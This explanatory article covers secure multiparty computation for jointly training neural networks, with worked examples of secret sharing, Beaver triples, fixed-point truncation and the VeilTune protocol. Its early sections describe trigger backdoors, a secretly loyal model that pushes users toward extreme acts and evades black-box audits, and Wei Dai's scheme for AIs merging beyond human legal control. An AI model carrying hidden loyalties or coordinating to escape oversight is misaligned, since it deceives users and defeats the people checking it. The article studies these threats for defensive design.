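# Secure multiparty computation for training a neural network that no single party controls

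## The problem of training a model together without trusting one another

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the output. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with a toy problem: two millionaires want to find out who is richer without disclosing anything else about their wealth. For about twenty years the subject stayed mostly theoretical. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, date the first notable general-purpose implementation to 2004 and estimate that protocols have become more than a hundred thousand times faster since. An early commercial use was a Danish auction of contracts to grow sugar beet. The farmers did not want to show their costs to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed the crop,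 so Danisco, the farmers' association and a group of researchers ran the auction as a three-party computation.

The agreed function can also be the training of a neural network, which sets the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. Suppose two parties, which could be companies, governments or AI systems, want to train one model on data from both, for both to use. If party A's computers run the training, party B has to worry that A will copy B's data or slip something into the model, such as a habit of favoring A that surfaces only in circumstances A has chosen. If B's computers run it, A has the same worries about B, and if an outside company runs it, both parties have them about the company. MPC is a way to train the model without a single operator.

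### Joint machines and joint laboratories

The AI version goes back at least to 2009, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, took up a proposal by Tim Freeman. An AI can announce what program it runs, but another AI has no reason to believe it. In Freeman's scheme, the first AI therefore rebuilds itself from scratch while the second watches, and hands its resources to the rebuilt copy. In Dai's version, which he named "secure joint construction", the new machine runs a program that both AIs have agreed on, and both of them shut down and give it everything they control. Two AIs that had struck a bargain would need no court to enforce it, because the machine that now owned all their resources would carry it out.

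Either AI might still cheat by withholding its resources. Dai proposed giving the joint program a fallback. If B fails to transfer its resources, the machine acts exactly as A would have acted alone, and vice versa, so neither side loses by transferring first. When another participant pressed for a formal model, Dai assumed a construction service that takes a program from each player and builds one machine for every distinct program it receives. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players would all submit the same program, which cooperates if everyone has transferred and defects otherwise. Dai acknowledged that this model simply assumed the necessary technology existed. The service is a trusted third party, which MPC is meant to replace with a protocol.

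Dai discussed two consequences of such coordination in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that can merge easily do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans should not count on those laws for protection. And an AI that humans can shut down or alter may be unable to merge with one that they cannot, which would put the controllable AI at a competitive disadvantage.

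In the 2009 picture, Dai's two AIs watch the construction of a machine whose source code they have both approved. This fits present-day AI badly, because a neural network's behavior lies in its weights, and approving the code that runs it settles very little about how it will behave. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that a security tool can flag a modified line of code in ordinary software, whereas poisoned training examples become part of a model's learned behavior and may leave no obvious trace. Two parties that want a neural network as their successor would therefore need to agree on the training program and watch the training run.

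The nearest human counterpart is a proposal for a joint American and Chinese AI laboratory. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that neither country would need to race if each could be sure of having the same models as the other. A promise to share would not be enough, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib propose that the two governments merge leading labs from both countries into the best-resourced lab in the world, which they suggest calling OpenSeek. It would train one base model and fine-tune a separate version for each country. The proposal settles who gets the model but not who operates the training, and each government would be relying on a base model that its rival's engineers had helped to make. Official cooperation is far from this. The two countries have a proposed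 dialogue on AI risk, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to limit even that to a modest exchange of technical practice.

### What a training step does

Training repeats one short routine very many times. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the routine for one of the smallest possible models, which answers a single yes-or-no question. The model is a list of weights w and a number b. Each training example is a list of numbers x and the right answer y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

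1. The forward pass computes the model's prediction. It multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds the results and b to get D = w·x + b, and squeezes D into a probability, P = 1/(1 + e^(−D)).
2. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. When the right answer is yes, the loss is −ln P, which is zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit for a confident wrong one.
3. The gradient gives the direction in which each weight would raise the loss. Here it comes out very simply: (P − y) times x for the weights, and P − y for b.
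4. The update moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction.

With x = (1, 2), w = (0.5, −0.25), b = 0 and a correct answer of yes, D is 0 and the model gives yes a probability of 0.5. The gradient is (−0.5, −1) for the weights and −0.5 for b. Subtracting one tenth of the gradient changes the weights to (0.55, −0.15) and b to 0.05. The model now gives yes a probability of 0.57 on the same example, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55.

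A language model is trained in the same four stages, but with billions of weights. The input is a stretch of text, the prediction is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Finding the gradient takes more work because the computation has to run backward through the layers one at a time. The update is usually more complicated too. The widely used optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and sets the size of each move by dividing the first by the square root of the second. These averages, called the optimizer state, add two numbers per weight that must be kept from one step to the next along with the weights.

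Whoever controls the machine can swap the examples, adjust a gradient, or overwrite some weights between two training steps. A partner who receives only the finished weights has no record of the training steps to check them against.

### What a backdoor is

The classic attack is to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only on inputs containing a trigger the attacker knows. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a small language model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. If the user suggests Quito, the finished model still answers Lima without the phrase, but answers Quito with it.

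A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered questions on which the planted behavior appears, and it is close to 1 when the backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model gets right, which was about 0.88 for the models in this example. Ordinary tests measure only clean accuracy, and a stealthy backdoor does not change it, so the model passes. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also covers backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, without tampering with the training data. A party with sole custody of the weights could do this after the last training step.

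A partner in a joint project would probably worry less about Quito than about a secret loyalty, a disposition to covertly advance one party's interests while otherwise behaving normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a narrow secret loyalty into three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models learned to encourage users toward extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user had shown extreme views of the right kind. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of new conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5 percent of those that didn't, and at most 1 percent of those involving a different politician.

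Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models. None exposed the loyalty in any model until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best result was 17 percent, for direct questioning of the middle-sized model. The models were small, each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge was tested with thirty completions, and the auditors could not inspect the weights. Still, a partner who receives a finished model and tests it by conversation is in much the same position. Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data, where an AI monitor picked out poisoned examples. That remedy is hard to reconcile with MPC, whose purpose is to hide each party's data from the others.

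### Contributors, computing parties and recipients

A participant in a joint run can have up to three roles. A data contributor supplies training examples. A computing party holds and runs the protocol on secret shares, which are random-looking pieces of the data and the weights that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. A recipient gets the output.

The parties that contribute data can also do the computing, or the two roles can be separate. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021), which presents a system for running MPC on graphics processors, describes both arrangements. In the first, three organizations pool their data and do the computing themselves. In the second, any number of clients split their data into shares among three cloud providers, which do the computing but contribute no data. Jagielski and colleagues work mostly with the second arrangement, and note that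 the servers cannot tamper with the training data because it comes from outside.

The designs differ in who receives the result. In *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), the servers hold shares of the trained model, which nobody has in readable form, and they must cooperate again for every later prediction. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would instead deliver a version of the model to each government. In Dai's construction, the two AIs supply the inputs and do the computation, and the system they build receives the result.

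Distinguishing the roles matters because a dishonest participant can do different damage in each. Chaudhari and colleagues count the two main kinds of dishonesty separately. Their attacker may poison the data of up to t of m contributors and corrupt up to T of N servers. Even if every server is honest, a contributor's dataset can still be poisoned.

### The trusted party that does not exist

Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an imaginary arrangement in which nothing could go wrong. Evans and colleagues reject the alternative of listing things that must not happen, such as one party learning another's data or forcing a wrong result, because nobody can tell when such a list is complete.

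In the ideal world, each participant i sends a private input xᵢ to a trusted party called the ideal functionality, which computes f(x₁, …, xₙ), returns the result, and reveals nothing else. An attacker may control some of the participants but never the trusted party, so it can only choose what those participants send and see what they receive. In the real world, there is no trusted party, and the participants exchange messages according to a protocol. The protocol is secure if whatever an attacker can achieve in the real world, an attacker could also achieve in the ideal one.

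Formally, the real collection consists of everything the attacker sees during a real run, together with the honest parties' outputs. The protocol is secure if for every real attacker there is a simulator, an attacker in the ideal world controlling the same participants, such that no efficient test can distinguish the real collection from the corresponding one in the ideal world, where the simulator produces the attacker's view. This must hold for all inputs of the honest parties. Since the simulator can use only what is available in the ideal world, its ability to fake the attacker's view shows that the real messages gave the attacker nothing extra. Some versions of the definition assume that corrupt parties follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see (honest-but-curious security), while others also allow them to deviate from it (malicious security).

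Chaudhari and colleagues specify the ideal functionality for training as a trusted party that receives a dataset Dᵢ and some auxiliary input aᵢ from each contributor, runs the agreed training algorithm f on all of them, and gives each server its share of the resulting model. No participant can adjust a gradient or overwrite a weight inside the trusted party, so in a malicious-secure protocol no participant, including a dishonest operator, can do so undetected.

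Participants can still do in the real world anything they can do in the ideal one. Suppose party B fills part of its dataset with "Quartz ledger:" examples. In the ideal world, the trusted party accepts the dataset as it is, trains on it faithfully, and returns a model with a backdoor. A secure protocol produces the same model, so it satisfies the definition of security even though party A now owns a backdoored model. B does not need many such examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights.

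The same reasoning applies to f. The trusted party would run a training program containing a trap as faithfully as a clean one, and the parties' agreement on the program's text does not show that all of them understood it. The definition also does not limit what a recipient can infer about the training data from the finished model, since the model is the output that everyone agreed to release.

The definition thus guarantees a correct evaluation of the agreed f on whatever inputs the parties chose, but it doesn't require f or those inputs to be benign. Chaudhari and colleagues also wanted a guarantee against poisoned data, so besides requiring the protocol to match the ideal functionality, they had to require the trained model to give correct answers despite the poisoning. A protocol can match the ideal functionality perfectly and still produce a model that gives wrong answers because of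 poisoned data.

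## How a training step is computed on secret shares

The computing parties do without the trusted party by splitting every secret number in the training run into shares and doing the arithmetic on the shares. They can add two shared numbers without exchanging messages. Multiplying them takes an exchange of messages, and most other operations in a neural network, such as finding the larger of two numbers or taking a square root, take many exchanges.

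In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first protocol to fine-tune a language model with the whole training step computed on shares, including the backward pass and the optimizer. They built it on CrypTen, a framework for machine learning under MPC that Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021) developed at Facebook. VeilTune has two computing parties, one that owns labeled examples and one that owns an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. The pretrained model is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 24 blocks of layers.

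RoBERTa-large's weights are public. Only the examples and the adapter are secret, and the adapter's owner receives the trained adapter in readable form at the end. VeilTune therefore falls far short of training a whole model that nobody can read, although a secret model would need the same operations. It also assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that a trusted dealer supplies random numbers.

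The adapter is a common type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of the public model multiplies its input h by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix W, and the adapted layer computes hW + hAB instead. The matrix A is 1,024 × 4 and B is 4 × 1,024, so together they hold 8,192 numbers, compared with about a million in W. Xie and colleagues adapt two matrices in each of the last eight blocks, for a total of 131,072 secret weights.

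### Sharing and adding

Suppose the parties do all their arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of every result. To share the number 7 between parties A and B, its owner draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 58, and gives it to A. B gets 49, because 58 + 49 = 107, which ends in 07. Whatever the secret is, each share on its own is equally likely to be any of the hundred numbers, so neither party learns anything about the 7. The top half of the range represents negative numbers, so 99 stands for −1 and 93 for −7.

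Suppose the parties also hold shares of 6, with 81 at A and 25 at B. To add the two secrets, each party adds its own two shares, without exchanging any messages. A gets 58 + 81 = 139, which is 39 modulo 100, and B gets 49 + 25 = 74. These new shares add up to 113, or 13, which is 7 + 6. To multiply a secret by a public number, each party multiplies its own share by that number. To triple the 7, A computes 3 × 58 = 174, or 74, and B computes 3 × 49 = 147, or 47. These shares add up to 121, or 21.

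Multiplying by a public matrix uses only these two operations, so in VeilTune each party can independently multiply its share of a layer's input by the public weights. In a joint model with secret weights, all of those products would need the more demanding method described next.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

If A and B each multiply their own shares of 7 and 6, A gets 58 × 81 = 4,698, which is 98 modulo 100, and B gets 49 × 25 = 1,225, which is 25. The total modulo 100 is 23 instead of 42. It leaves out 58 × 25 and 49 × 81, and neither party can compute either product alone because each product uses one share from A and one from B.

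Donald Beaver published the standard method for multiplying secret-shared numbers in 1991. Before the computation starts, the two parties receive shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. Neither party knows a, b or c. In this example a is 34 and b is 71, so c is 2,414, which is 14 modulo 100.

| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 58 | 49 |
| y | 6 | 81 | 25 |
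| a | 34 | 90 | 44 |
| b | 71 | 15 | 56 |
| c = ab | 14 | 62 | 52 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x. A gets 58 − 90 = −32, or 68, and B gets 5. They tell each other these numbers, so both now know that x − a is 73.
2. They do the same with y and b. A gets 66, B gets −31, or 69, and both learn that y − b is 35.
3. Each party takes its share of c, adds 73 times its share of b, and adds 35 times its share of a. A alone also adds 73 × 35. This gives A 62 + 1,095 + 3,150 + 2,555 = 6,862, or 62, and B 52 + 4,088 + 1,540 = 5,680, or 80.
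4. The results are shares of the product: 62 + 80 = 142, or 42.

The method works because x = 73 + a and y = 35 + b, so xy = ab + 73b + 35a + 73 × 35. It is also private because a is random and unknown, so the 73 that both parties saw would have been equally likely for any other x.

Each triple can be used for only one multiplication. If the parties masked another secret x′ with the same a, both would see x − a and x′ − a, and could subtract them to learn the difference between the two secrets. Mohassel and Zhang found a harmless exception in *SecureML* (2017). A training example stays the same throughout training, so the parties can mask it once and use the masked version every time the example comes up.

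Mohassel and Zhang also applied the method to whole matrices. The parties prepare random matrices U and V and the product UV, mask one secret matrix with U and the other with V, and follow the same four steps. Multiplying a batch of 32 rows of 1,024 numbers by a secret 1,024 by 1,024 matrix takes about 33.6 million multiplications. Each party would send about 67 million numbers if every multiplication used a separate triple, but a matrix triple reduces this to one number for each entry of the two matrices, or about 1.1 million. Each party can send them all in one message, so the number of times the parties must wait for each other depends on how many operations must run in sequence, and hardly at all on the width of the layers.

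Some protocols, such as *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), don't need triples. *NOMAI* uses Shamir's secret sharing, in which the secret is a random polynomial's value at zero and each party holds the value at some other point. When each party multiplies its shares of two secrets, it gets a point on the product polynomial, whose value at zero is the product of the secrets but whose degree is twice as high. The parties then run a short protocol to reduce the degree. With enough points, one polynomial can also carry several secrets. The method needs an honest majority, so it doesn't work for two parties who distrust each other. *NOMAI*'s main results are still for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits.

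### Fractions and truncation

Shares are whole numbers, while weights and gradients are mostly fractions. The parties therefore use a fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every number by a large constant and rounds the result. VeilTune works modulo 2⁶⁴ and multiplies by 2¹⁶, so 1.5 becomes 98,304.

Multiplying two encoded numbers gives a result at the wrong scale. Suppose the parties keep one decimal place and work modulo 10,000. Then 1.5 is encoded as 15 and 2.4 as 24, and their product is 360, which decodes to 36.0 instead of 3.6. The parties have to drop the last digit to correct this, but they hold only shares of the number.

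Mohassel and Zhang let each party shorten its own share. Suppose A's share of 360 is 4,712 and B's is 5,648, which add up to 10,360. B reads its share as the negative number 5,648 − 10,000 = −4,352, so that the two shares add up to 360 without wrapping around. A drops the last digit and gets 471, B gets −435, and the sum is the correct 36. Rounding can make the result off by one in the last place.

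Occasionally the result is badly wrong. If A's share is 212 and B's is 148, they add up to 360 without passing 10,000. B still treats its share as a negative number, −9,852, and shortens it to −985. A shortens its share to 21, and the sum is −964, which represents −96.4. This happens whenever A's random share lies between 0 and 360, which is about 3.6 percent of the time. The chance grows in proportion to the product.

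With 64-bit shares, such failures are much rarer. Xie and colleagues put the probability at about |x| × 2⁻³¹ for a product x, or roughly one in two billion when x is 1. They take this formula from SecureML's analysis, which allows for twice the failure rate of the toy example. But when a failure occurs, the result is off by about 2³², or four billion.

How much truncation failures matter depends on the length of the training run and the size of its numbers. For a linear regression trained for 1,000 steps, Mohassel and Zhang put the chance of any failure at about 1 in 4,000, and they expected a failure to spoil only one feature of one example. In *Adam in Private* (2021), Attrapadung, Hamada and colleagues calculated that the truncation methods then in use could fail at least once with a probability above 90 percent during fifteen passes through MNIST. In the upper blocks of RoBERTa, some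 numbers reach about 1,500, and by Xie and colleagues' formula, squaring one of them fails about once in a thousand attempts.

Some methods are exact. Attrapadung and colleagues have the parties compute on shares whether the sum wrapped around, and subtract the error if it did. Knott and colleagues also correct for wrapping when there are more than two parties, because the failure probability then rises quickly, as their *Supplemental Material for CrypTen* explains. These corrections add communication to every multiplication. Xie and colleagues kept the uncorrected method and looked for a way to tolerate its failures.

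### Why nonlinear functions are difficult

Neural networks need operations other than addition and multiplication. The simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. It can't be applied to each share separately. Modulo 100, the shares of 7 were 58 and 49. A would read 58 as negative and replace it with 0, B would keep 49, and the result would be 49 instead of 7. The backward pass has the same difficulty, as *TL++* (2026) notes, because the derivative of ReLU is 1 or 0 depending on the sign of the combined number.

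To find the sign of a shared number x, the parties work on its bits. Each party splits its 64-bit share into bits and secret-shares every bit with the other. The parties then add the two shares with an adder circuit. Exclusive-or gates, like addition, need no communication, but each AND gate is a multiplication and uses up a triple of random bits. An efficient adder for two 64-bit numbers needs about six successive layers of AND gates. The top bit of the sum is the sign. The parties convert it into an additively shared bit that is 0 when x is negative and 1 otherwise, then multiply x by that bit to get ReLU.

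In VeilTune, each party sends 432 bytes for a comparison of this kind and 16 bytes, or two masked 64-bit numbers, for a multiplication. Computing only the branch of an if-statement that applies would reveal the condition, so the parties compute both results, x and y, and combine them with a secret bit s as sx + (1 − s)y.

Language models also use several functions with no exact recipe in additions, multiplications and comparisons:

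- Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total.
- GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it.
- LayerNorm shifts and rescales the numbers at each position so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, for which it needs an inverse square root.

The parties have to approximate eˣ, 1/x and 1/√x using only additions and multiplications. CrypTen computes eˣ as (1 + x/2ⁿ) raised to the power 2ⁿ, which takes n squarings. It finds 1/x by Newton's method, which starts from a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with y(2 − xy). For 1/√x, the replacement is y(3 − xy²)/2. Newton's method needs a reasonable starting guess, and no single public guess works for every possible secret x.

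### From handwritten digits to language models

Early systems mostly replaced functions that are hard to compute on secret shares with easier ones. Mohassel and Zhang's SecureML, the first system to train a neural network under MPC, used two servers to train a three-layer network on MNIST. It computed ReLU with a garbled circuit, an encrypted circuit that one party prepares and the other evaluates. In place of softmax, it divided the ReLU of each score by the sum of the ReLUs of all the scores. The network reached 93.4 percent accuracy, against 94.5 percent for ordinary training with softmax. SecureNN, published two years later, used three parties and trained convolutional networks, which suit images better, to more than 99 percent accuracy on MNIST.

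In *QUOTIENT*, Agrawal, Kusner and colleagues (2019) redesigned the training algorithm. They restricted the weights in the forward and backward passes to −1, 0 and 1, so that multiplying by a weight became a choice between subtracting, ignoring and adding a number. They also adapted AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, by averaging absolute values instead of taking the square root of averaged squares, and dividing only by powers of two. They report accuracy about 6 percentage points above SecureML's.

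Substitutes for functions such as softmax need testing every time machine learning changes, and some reduce accuracy. According to Attrapadung and colleagues, Keller and Sun had found that a popular substitute for softmax did so, sometimes significantly. In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (2021), Keller and Sun therefore designed protocols for the exponentials in softmax and the inverse square roots in Adam.

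Attrapadung and colleagues computed Adam and softmax without simplifying either. Their protocol uses three parties, at most one of which may be corrupt. It reached 95.64 percent accuracy on MNIST after one pass through the data, the same as ordinary training. They also ran it on AlexNet and VGG16, image classifiers with millions of weights.

Language models are larger than earlier networks and use a wider range of numbers. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) avoids the backward pass by running only the forward pass under MPC. The data owner computes the loss in the clear and searches for a better prompt by trying candidates. This saves the parties a lot of work, but it reveals the model's outputs to the data owner, and Xie and colleagues found that these are enough to copy a secret adapter.

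### The forward pass in VeilTune

VeilTune treats classification as filling in a blank. To judge whether a film review is favorable, the parties append "It was" and a blank to the review, then compare the model's scores for two words, one chosen to represent each answer.

The first sixteen blocks have no adapter, so the data owner runs them alone and in the clear. It then secret-shares the result, and both parties work on shares from there on. They skip the usual padding of examples to the same length, and in the last block they compute little besides the output at the blank, which is the only output that affects the loss. These savings require the length of each example and the position of its blank to be public.

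CrypTen's standard approximations proved accurate over too narrow a range of inputs for training. Its inverse square root is accurate only for inputs between about 0.1 and 100, but some LayerNorm variances are above 100 and almost all of Adam's averages of squared gradients are below 0.1. An approximation error during inference affects only one output, but during training it enters the optimizer state and affects later updates.

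Xie and colleagues therefore rescale each number before taking its inverse square root. They write v as u × 2ᵉ, with u between ½ and 1. For example, 200 is 0.78125 × 2⁸. A public linear function of u gives a starting guess that is always within 2.3 percent of 1/√u. In this example, a guess of 1.11 becomes 1.1308 after one Newton step and 1.1314 after two. Dividing by 2⁴ gives 0.0707, which is 1/√200. The parties can't look at v to find e, so they compare v with 41 public powers of two in parallel. The comparisons produce secret bits that mark the right exponent, and the parties use these bits to select the matching scaling by multiplication. The method works for any v from 0.0001 to 10 million.

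To compute the exponential in softmax, the parties first find the largest score by comparing scores in pairs and eliminating the smaller of each pair until one remains. They subtract it from all the scores, so that every exponent a is zero or less. A polynomial of degree 6 approximates eᵃ accurately near zero but not far from it. At a = −10, it gives about 847 instead of 0.000045. VeilTune therefore divides a by 128, applies the polynomial, and squares the result seven times to undo the division.

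GELU differs from ReLU by at most 0.00013 for numbers at least 4 away from zero, so VeilTune uses ReLU there and a polynomial in between. It chooses the formula with two comparisons. Xie and colleagues run these on shortened, 32-bit copies of the shares, with less than half the usual overhead. The shortened comparison can get a number's sign wrong when the number is within 1 of zero, but VeilTune uses the polynomial there regardless of sign. Near 4, the two formulas agree closely, so a wrong choice makes little difference.

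With VeilTune's modified functions, the training gradient on a batch of film reviews had a relative error of about half a percent. With CrypTen's standard functions, the error was about 800 million times the size of the gradient.

### The backward pass and Adam

The backward pass is easier than the forward pass because the parties have already done the difficult computations. It starts from the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, p − y, as in the yes-or-no model, and the parties can subtract their shares without communicating. They then pass the gradient back through the blocks one at a time.

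At a public weight matrix, each party on its own multiplies its share of the gradient by the matrix's transpose. At a GELU, the parties multiply the gradient by the function's derivative, which they computed and saved as shares during the forward pass. Softmax and LayerNorm likewise need only multiplications by saved values. When a gradient δ arrives at a layer with an adapter, the gradient for B is (hA)ᵀδ and the gradient for A is hᵀ(δBᵀ), where ᵀ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. These are products of shared matrices, so the parties compute them with matrix triples.

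Many gradients are too small for VeilTune's encoding. Its smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁶, about 0.000015, and anything much smaller becomes zero. The parties therefore multiply the gradient by 256 at the start of the backward pass and divide by 256 at the end. Ordinary low-precision training uses the same technique. Without this scaling, the error in the gradient was about 16 percent.

Adam then updates the two running averages and the weights. For a gradient g, VeilTune computes

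m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,

w ← w − η × m/√(v + ε²),

where w is a weight, η is a public step size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying by 0.9 or 0.999 takes no communication, because these are public numbers. Squaring g takes one exchange, and the inverse square root takes the procedure described above, which the parties run for all 131,072 weights at once. The weights and both averages stay in shares from one step to the next.

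Underflow is a bigger danger here. Suppose the first gradient for some weight is 0.001. Then m is 0.0001, but v is only 0.000000001 and would become zero on shares. ε² would too, so the parties would divide by zero. Such underflow is normal. In one of Xie and colleagues' tasks, 91 percent of the v values were too small to represent.

VeilTune keeps Adam's running averages large enough for the encoding by multiplying the gradient by 8,192 before it enters Adam, and ε by the same number. In the example, m rises from 0.0001 to 0.8192 and v from 0.000000001 to about 0.067, both of which the encoding can hold. The update is unchanged because m, √v and ε all grow by the same factor, so m/√v is still about 3.16. To keep the averages from growing too large, VeilTune also limits each gradient to the range from −1 to 1 before scaling it.

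### Skipping corrupted steps

A training step truncates millions of numbers, so even rare truncation failures occur regularly. They are easy to recognize because they typically produce gradient entries around 10 million, while normal entries in these experiments are around 1 or smaller. Of 1,650 training steps, 1,037 had a largest entry below 1, 532 had one above a million, and 81 fell in between.

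VeilTune compares the size of every gradient entry with 10 and combines the results into one secret bit s, which is 1 if all entries pass and 0 otherwise. The parties then replace each weight and each running average by

old value + s × (new value − old value).

If s is 1, this is the new value, and if s is 0, nothing changes. A further check catches failures inside the Adam update. The parties never reveal s, so neither learns which steps had no effect. Revealing it could leak information, since large secret numbers make failures more likely.

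Xie and colleagues tested the result on four tasks, training on just sixteen examples for each possible answer and averaging over three runs. The model had to classify film reviews (SST-2) and business reviews (Yelp) as positive or negative, identify the topic of a news story (AG News), and decide whether one statement follows from another (RTE).

| Task | Average length in tokens | Steps skipped | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, VeilTune |
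|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | about 10% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| AG News | 56 | about 40% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| RTE | 68 | about 40% | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| Yelp | 100 | about 50% | 92.0% | 90.3% |

Accuracy falls by 0.3 to 1.7 points. This is no larger than the usual variation between runs with different training examples, so with three runs per task it is hard to tell how much of the loss is real. Dropping up to half of the steps did surprisingly little harm. When Xie and colleagues dropped the same steps in ordinary training, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points.

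In one run on RTE, 38 of the 100 steps contained a failure. Skipping those steps gave 65.7 percent accuracy, while keeping them gave 52.7 percent, little better than guessing between two answers. Mohassel and Zhang's expectation that a failure would spoil only one feature of one example does not hold for Adam, because its updates depend on past gradients. Even in exact arithmetic, one gradient of 10 million would make v so large that the affected weight would hardly move for thousands of steps, because v shrinks by only a thousandth per step.

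Skipping bad steps is unlikely to be enough for much larger runs. The fraction of bad steps rose from about a tenth to a half as the inputs grew from 17 to 100 tokens. If failures occur independently, a step with ten times as many products as one on Yelp would succeed only about once in a thousand times, so almost all the training would be wasted. The parties would then have to accept the overhead of exact truncation or use longer shares. Shares of 128 bits would make failures negligible but double the size of every masked number the parties exchange.

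## How many parties must collude to read, change or block the model

With two computing parties, neither can read the other's secrets alone, but either can end the run by disconnecting. With more parties, the designers can choose the threshold, which is the number of parties that must combine their shares to recover a secret. The threshold also determines how many parties must withhold their shares to keep the model from the rest.

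### Additive, replicated and Shamir sharing

Additive sharing works for any number of parties, each holding one share. Recovering the secret takes all n shares, so this is an n-of-n scheme. If one party loses its shares of the weights, nobody can ever read the model.

Tan and colleagues use a 2-of-3 scheme called replicated secret sharing, in which two of the three parties hold each piece of a secret. To share the number 7 modulo 100, the owner splits it into 58, 21 and 28, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Party 1 gets 58 and 21, party 2 gets 21 and 28, and party 3 gets 28 and 58. Each party lacks one piece and so learns nothing alone, but any two parties together have all three pieces and can recover the 7.

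The copies let the parties multiply secrets without a Beaver triple. Suppose the owner of a second secret, 6, splits it into 81, 13 and 12 and hands out the pieces in the same way. Multiplying the two sums gives nine terms, such as 58 × 13, and some party holds both factors of each term. Each party adds up three of the nine terms, and the results are 53, 89 and 0, which total 142, or 42 modulo 100. Each party then masks its result and sends it to one neighbor, so that everyone again holds two pieces.

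Replicated sharing becomes unwieldy as the group grows. Five parties with a threshold of three must split each secret into ten pieces, one for each pair of parties, and give each piece to the three parties outside that pair. Each party therefore stores six pieces of every secret.

In Shamir's scheme, which *NOMAI* uses, each party stores only one share. To share 7 with a threshold of two, the owner picks a random line whose value at zero is 7, such as 7 + 30z, and gives party i the line's value at z = i. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can have any value at zero, but two points determine the line. A threshold of k requires a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a threshold of three requires a parabola. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, because recovering the secret can involve division.

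### Why multiplication calls for an honest majority

Suppose three parties hold Shamir shares of 7 and 6, and each multiplies its own two shares.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7, from 7 + 30z | 37 | 67 | 97 |
| Shares of 6, from 6 + 50z | 56 | 5 | 55 |
| Products of the shares | 52 | 32 | 83 |

Parties 1 and 2 can recover the first secret by doubling party 1's share and subtracting party 2's, since 74 − 67 = 7. The same calculation on the products gives 104 − 32 = 72 instead of the correct 42. The products lie on a parabola rather than a line, because (7 + 30z)(6 + 50z) contains a z² term. Finding the parabola's value at zero takes three points: 3 × 52 − 3 × 32 + 83 = 143, which is 42 modulo 101.

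Another multiplication would raise the degree again, so the parties first bring it back down. Each party splits its product into shares along its own new random line and distributes them among the parties. Each party then combines the shares it received, using the same multipliers of 3, −3 and 1, and gets a point on a new line whose value at zero is 42.

Shares with a threshold of k lie on a polynomial of degree k − 1. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2k − 2, so it takes 2k − 1 parties to determine it. Five parties can therefore use a threshold of at most three, which protects the secrets only if no more than two parties collude. The requirement that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt is called the honest-majority assumption. If it fails, the protocol offers no guarantees, as Escudero explains in *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation*.

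Additive sharing with Beaver triples can withstand a dishonest majority, in which all parties but one may be corrupt. If no trusted dealer supplies the triples, the parties can make them using oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages and the sender does not learn which. Oblivious transfer can only be computationally secure, according to lecture slides from MIT's cryptography course, so a powerful enough computer could break it. With an honest majority, protocols can be secure against unlimited computing power.

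### Training on encrypted weights

Another method is homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone add and multiply encrypted numbers without the secret key. In threshold homomorphic encryption, the parties jointly create one public key, and each keeps a share of the matching secret key. They can then train the model while its weights are encrypted, and the weights stay unreadable unless enough key holders help decrypt them.

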